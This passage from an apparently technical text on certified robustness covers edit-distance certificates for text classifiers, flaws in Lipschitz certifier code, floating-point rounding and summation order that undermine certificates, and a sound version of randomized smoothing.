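Cameras give another reason to model inputs as continuous. The light reaching a camera varies continuously, but the camera rounds each brightness to a level. Near the threshold between two levels, an arbitrarily small change in the light moves the stored value by a whole level. By the connectedness theorem, the function from light to label is discontinuous somewhere unless it is constant. If the brightness at each pixel can change by up to t levels before rounding, the stored value can change by up to t + 1, so the certificate needs an ℓ∞ radius above t + 1 levels.

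### Counting edits in a text

Texts can differ in length, so there is no norm for the change from one to another. The usual substitute is the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one text into the other. It is 1 between "cold" and "gold" and 2 between "form" and "from". *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) points out that this distance is a metric, so the Lipschitz condition makes sense for text. Different texts are at least 1 apart, so every text classifier is continuous with δ = 1.

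Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, certify a whole number of edits. Earlier methods either left out insertions and deletions or gave probabilistic guarantees based on smoothing. If each edit changes the margin by at most L, the new certificate covers

k = ⌊margin / L⌋ edits,

where the brackets mean rounding down. A margin of 2.7 with L = 1 certifies two edits. If the ratio is exactly a whole number, though, the last edit could reduce the margin to 0 and produce a tie, so only k − 1 edits are safe.

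To find L, the researchers multiply the constants of the layers, as for images. The network first turns each character into a vector of 150 numbers. The Levenshtein distance doesn't apply to sequences of such vectors, so they use a related measure, the ERP distance. Inserting or deleting a vector adds its norm to the distance, and replacing one vector with another adds the norm of their difference. One edit to the text therefore adds at most the largest norm of any character's vector or the largest distance between two of them, whichever is greater. A convolution then combines each character with its neighbours. Every vector enters the convolution once for each position in the window, so the layer's constant is the sum of the norms of the weight matrices for those positions. During training, the program divides each layer's output by the layer's constant, which keeps L at 1 or below.

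The table gives the results for the version with the highest certified accuracy at one edit on each dataset.

| Dataset | Clean accuracy | Exact robust accuracy, one edit | Certified accuracy, one edit | Certified accuracy, two edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News (news topics) | 74.8% | 62.1% | 38.8% | 13.9% |
| SST-2 (film review sentences) | 69.7% | 45.2% | 18.7% | 1.8% |
| Fake-News (articles) | 98.0% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 75.3% |
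| IMDB (film reviews) | 74.6% | 67.4% | 31.4% | 5.9% |

The exact figures come from running the network on every text one edit away. This is possible because there are at most 85,686 such texts for any text in AG-News. Checking them all took 29 seconds per original text, while computing a certificate took about 0.01 seconds. For two edits, the number of texts can reach billions, so only the certificate is practical.

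The SST-2 result is weaker than it looks. A classifier that gives every sentence the same label is right about 56% of the time, and no number of edits can change its label, so its certified accuracy is also about 56%. With ordinary training, the same kind of network used for the SST-2 result reached a clean accuracy of 86% to 89% but a certified accuracy of 0. The high Fake-News figures come from only 50 articles.

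The number of edits is also a poor measure of how much the meaning changes. Getting from "film" to "movie" takes five edits, but replacing one letter turns "now" into "not", which can reverse what a sentence claims. The true label can therefore change at a radius of one edit.

Language models take tokens as input. A token usually groups several characters, and editing one letter can change how a word splits into tokens. Abad Rocamora and colleagues' certificates don't cover transformers, because their method would need a Lipschitz constant for tokenization and another for attention, which has no global Lipschitz constant.

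### Errors in the certifying program

A correct theorem doesn't protect users from a faulty program. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, found three flaws in the code that Leino and colleagues released for GloRo networks, which abstain when they can't certify a radius:

- For layers with very small weights, the code could compute Lipschitz constants that were too low.
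- When all scores were equal, it certified every radius. In the two-input network this would happen at (−1, 0), where the definition requires abstention and the robustness radius is 0.71.
- Rounding could turn a tiny Lipschitz constant into exactly 0, which also certified every radius.

To demonstrate the first flaw, they prepared an MNIST network without training it for robustness. The code reported a certified accuracy of 98.42% at an ℓ2 radius of 1.58. Attacks then found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the certified images, so at most 13.2% of the 10,000 test images could have been robust. Someone could publish such a network and use the certifier to support a false claim that it is robust.

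The code estimates each layer's constant by power iteration, which approaches the constant from below because it measures the stretch of a single vector. As a result, the radii tend to be too large. If the starting vector is perpendicular to the direction of greatest stretch, the estimates may never reach the maximum.

Tobler and colleagues instead use Gram iteration, which approaches the constant from above. It starts from the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. This equals the square root of the sum of the squared singular values, so it is at least as large as the largest singular value. Replacing the matrix M with MᵀM squares every singular value, so the largest one accounts for a larger share of the sum with each repetition. After n repetitions, the 2ⁿ-th root of the resulting matrix's Frobenius norm is an upper bound on the original matrix's largest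 singular value.

The earlier example used a matrix that stretches two perpendicular directions by factors of 2 and 1.8, with a starting vector halfway between those directions. The true constant is 2, and the two methods give these estimates of it.

| Repetitions | Power iteration | Gram iteration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.903 | 2.691 |
| 1 | 1.923 | 2.269 |
| 2 | 1.942 | 2.092 |
| 3 | 1.958 | 2.021 |
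| 4 | 1.970 | 2.002 |

After four repetitions, power iteration would give a radius about 1.5% too large, which is not a valid certificate. Gram iteration would give a valid radius that is about 0.1% too small.

Tobler and colleagues wrote their certifier in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in checker for proofs about code. Assuming a few standard facts of linear algebra, they proved that every certificate the program issues holds for the network in real arithmetic. The program calculates with exact fractions. When it cuts off long decimals to save time, it adds a bound on the resulting error.

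On networks with ordinary GloRo training, the verified program's certified accuracy was only slightly lower than the unverified code's. It was 95.40% compared with 95.41% on MNIST at radius 0.3, and 35.95% compared with 36.17% on CIFAR-10 at radius 0.141. Computing the Lipschitz bounds for the CIFAR-10 network took 19 hours, but this only has to be done once, and each certificate then takes about 8 milliseconds.

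### Rounding inside the network

The proof in Dafny describes a network that computes with real numbers. Deployed networks often use float32 numbers, which have 24 significant binary digits, or about seven decimal digits. In a follow-up, *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray found that the verified method produced false certificates.

For three normally trained networks, the false certificates had radii between about 4 · 10⁻⁸ and 2 · 10⁻⁶. Balls that small contain no second 8-bit image. At the usual radii of 0.141 to 0.3, a search through 8-bit images near the certified test images found no false certificate, because the rounding errors were too small compared with the margins.

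Rounding errors can be large. Murray altered the weights of the MNIST network so that its rounding errors grew about a millionfold, while its Lipschitz constants stayed the same and its accuracy remained at 98.33%. The search then found counterexamples to 24 of 9,549 certificates at radius 0.3. For a similarly altered CIFAR-10 network, it found counterexamples to 370 certificates, or 7.9%. The true numbers may be higher, because the search can miss counterexamples.

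Increasing L wouldn't solve the problem, because rounding can move the output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. Any function on finitely many numbers has some Lipschitz constant, but two float32 numbers near 0 can be about 10⁻⁴⁵ apart, so the constant could be too large to certify anything.

Murray therefore keeps the L of the exact network and treats rounding separately. The new check certifies a radius r if, for every other class,

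> m > L · r + E₀ + Eᵣ.

Here m is the computed score of the predicted class at x minus that of the other class. E₀ bounds the rounding error in this difference at x, and Eᵣ bounds it at every input within r of x. The proof subtracts E₀ from m to get a lower bound on the exact difference at x. It then uses L to get a lower bound on the exact difference at x′, and subtracts Eᵣ to get a lower bound on the computed difference there.

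The error terms depend strongly on the number format. When a program adds n products, the rounding error is at most

((1 + u)ⁿ − 1) · (the sum of the absolute products),

apart from a tiny extra term for numbers near 0. For float32, u is 2⁻²⁴, and with n = 3,072 the factor is about 0.00018. For float16, a format with only 11 significant binary digits, u is 2⁻¹¹ and the factor is about 3.5, which makes the bound useless. This matters for large networks such as LipNeXt, which Hu and colleagues train in low precision. A certificate that allows for rounding has to use the precision in which the finished network runs.

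Murray's check rejected every certificate that the search had refuted. It lowered certified accuracy only slightly except on CIFAR-10, where higher-precision measurements before deployment recovered most of the loss. A proof checker verified the theorems, but these results came from a separate Python program that has not been proved correct.

### The order of additions

Rounded sums also depend on the order in which a machine adds the terms. Suppose a program rounds to three significant digits after each addition. Adding 4 + 4 + 2 + 1,000 from left to right gives 1,010. Adding from right to left gives 1,000, because the program rounds the sum back to 1,000 after adding each small number.

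Careful verifiers round their lower bounds down and their upper bounds up, as Zhou and colleagues do in their interval arithmetic. The bounds then contain the exact sum, but not necessarily the sum that every machine computes. In the example, adding from left to right involves no rounding, so both bounds are 1,010 and exclude the other machine's result.

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, prove that interval methods and several related methods have this gap. The order of additions can depend on the hardware, the software library and even the number of images in a batch. Szász and colleagues built MNIST networks whose behaviour changes with such details. On one graphics card, one network's accuracy was 0.11% when it processed images singly and 98.11% when it processed ten at a time. All eight verifiers they tested missed the hidden behaviour in two of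 the networks. In one of those two, some order of additions would trigger the behaviour, but none of the tested set-ups did.

A certificate for the running program therefore needs one more "for every":

> For every x′ that the machine can represent with ‖x′ − x‖ < r, and every order of additions it may use, the program gives x′ the same label as x.

Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the order with the lowest sum is NP-hard in general, but a proof needs only a lower bound on that sum, which is easier to compute. Murray's error factor is valid for every order of additions as long as the number format is fixed. The machine-checked version of the proof, however, assumes one particular order.

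### Sound smoothing with finite precision

In randomized smoothing, the certified radius depends on the overlap between the noise distributions around two nearby images. Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, show that rounding can almost eliminate this overlap. Adding noise to a pixel value in float32 can produce some numbers that adding noise to a neighbouring value cannot. The effect is small for a single value but accumulates over thousands. For a typical CIFAR-10 image, they find a second image that differs by at most two grey levels in each value, yet at most one in five million noisy copies of the first image could also be a noisy copy of the second.

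A base classifier that detects these traces can give almost all noisy copies of one image the same label, yet label noisy copies of a very close image differently. Voráček and Hein built such a classifier for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images in two classes. Standard smoothing gave it a certified accuracy of 100% at an ℓ2 radius of 3, although every image had an adversarial example within distance 1.

Their repair puts the noisy images back on a grid by rounding each noisy value to a whole number of grey levels, from a range wide enough to include nearly all the noise. Rounding followed by the original network is itself a base classifier, so the radius formula still applies. The program calculates the probability of each whole number with high precision and draws from these probabilities using random 64-bit integers, without ever adding Gaussian noise. The two clouds then consist of the same grid points,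 and their overlap matches the theory.

For an ordinary network, certified accuracy on 500 CIFAR-10 images stayed within 0.4 percentage points of standard smoothing's. Drawing the noise once and reusing it for every image kept certification time to 9.87 seconds per image, compared with 9.82 for standard smoothing. Fresh noise for each image would have raised the time to 31.7 seconds. With reused noise, each certificate still fails with a probability of at most 0.001, but one unlucky draw can invalidate many certificates.
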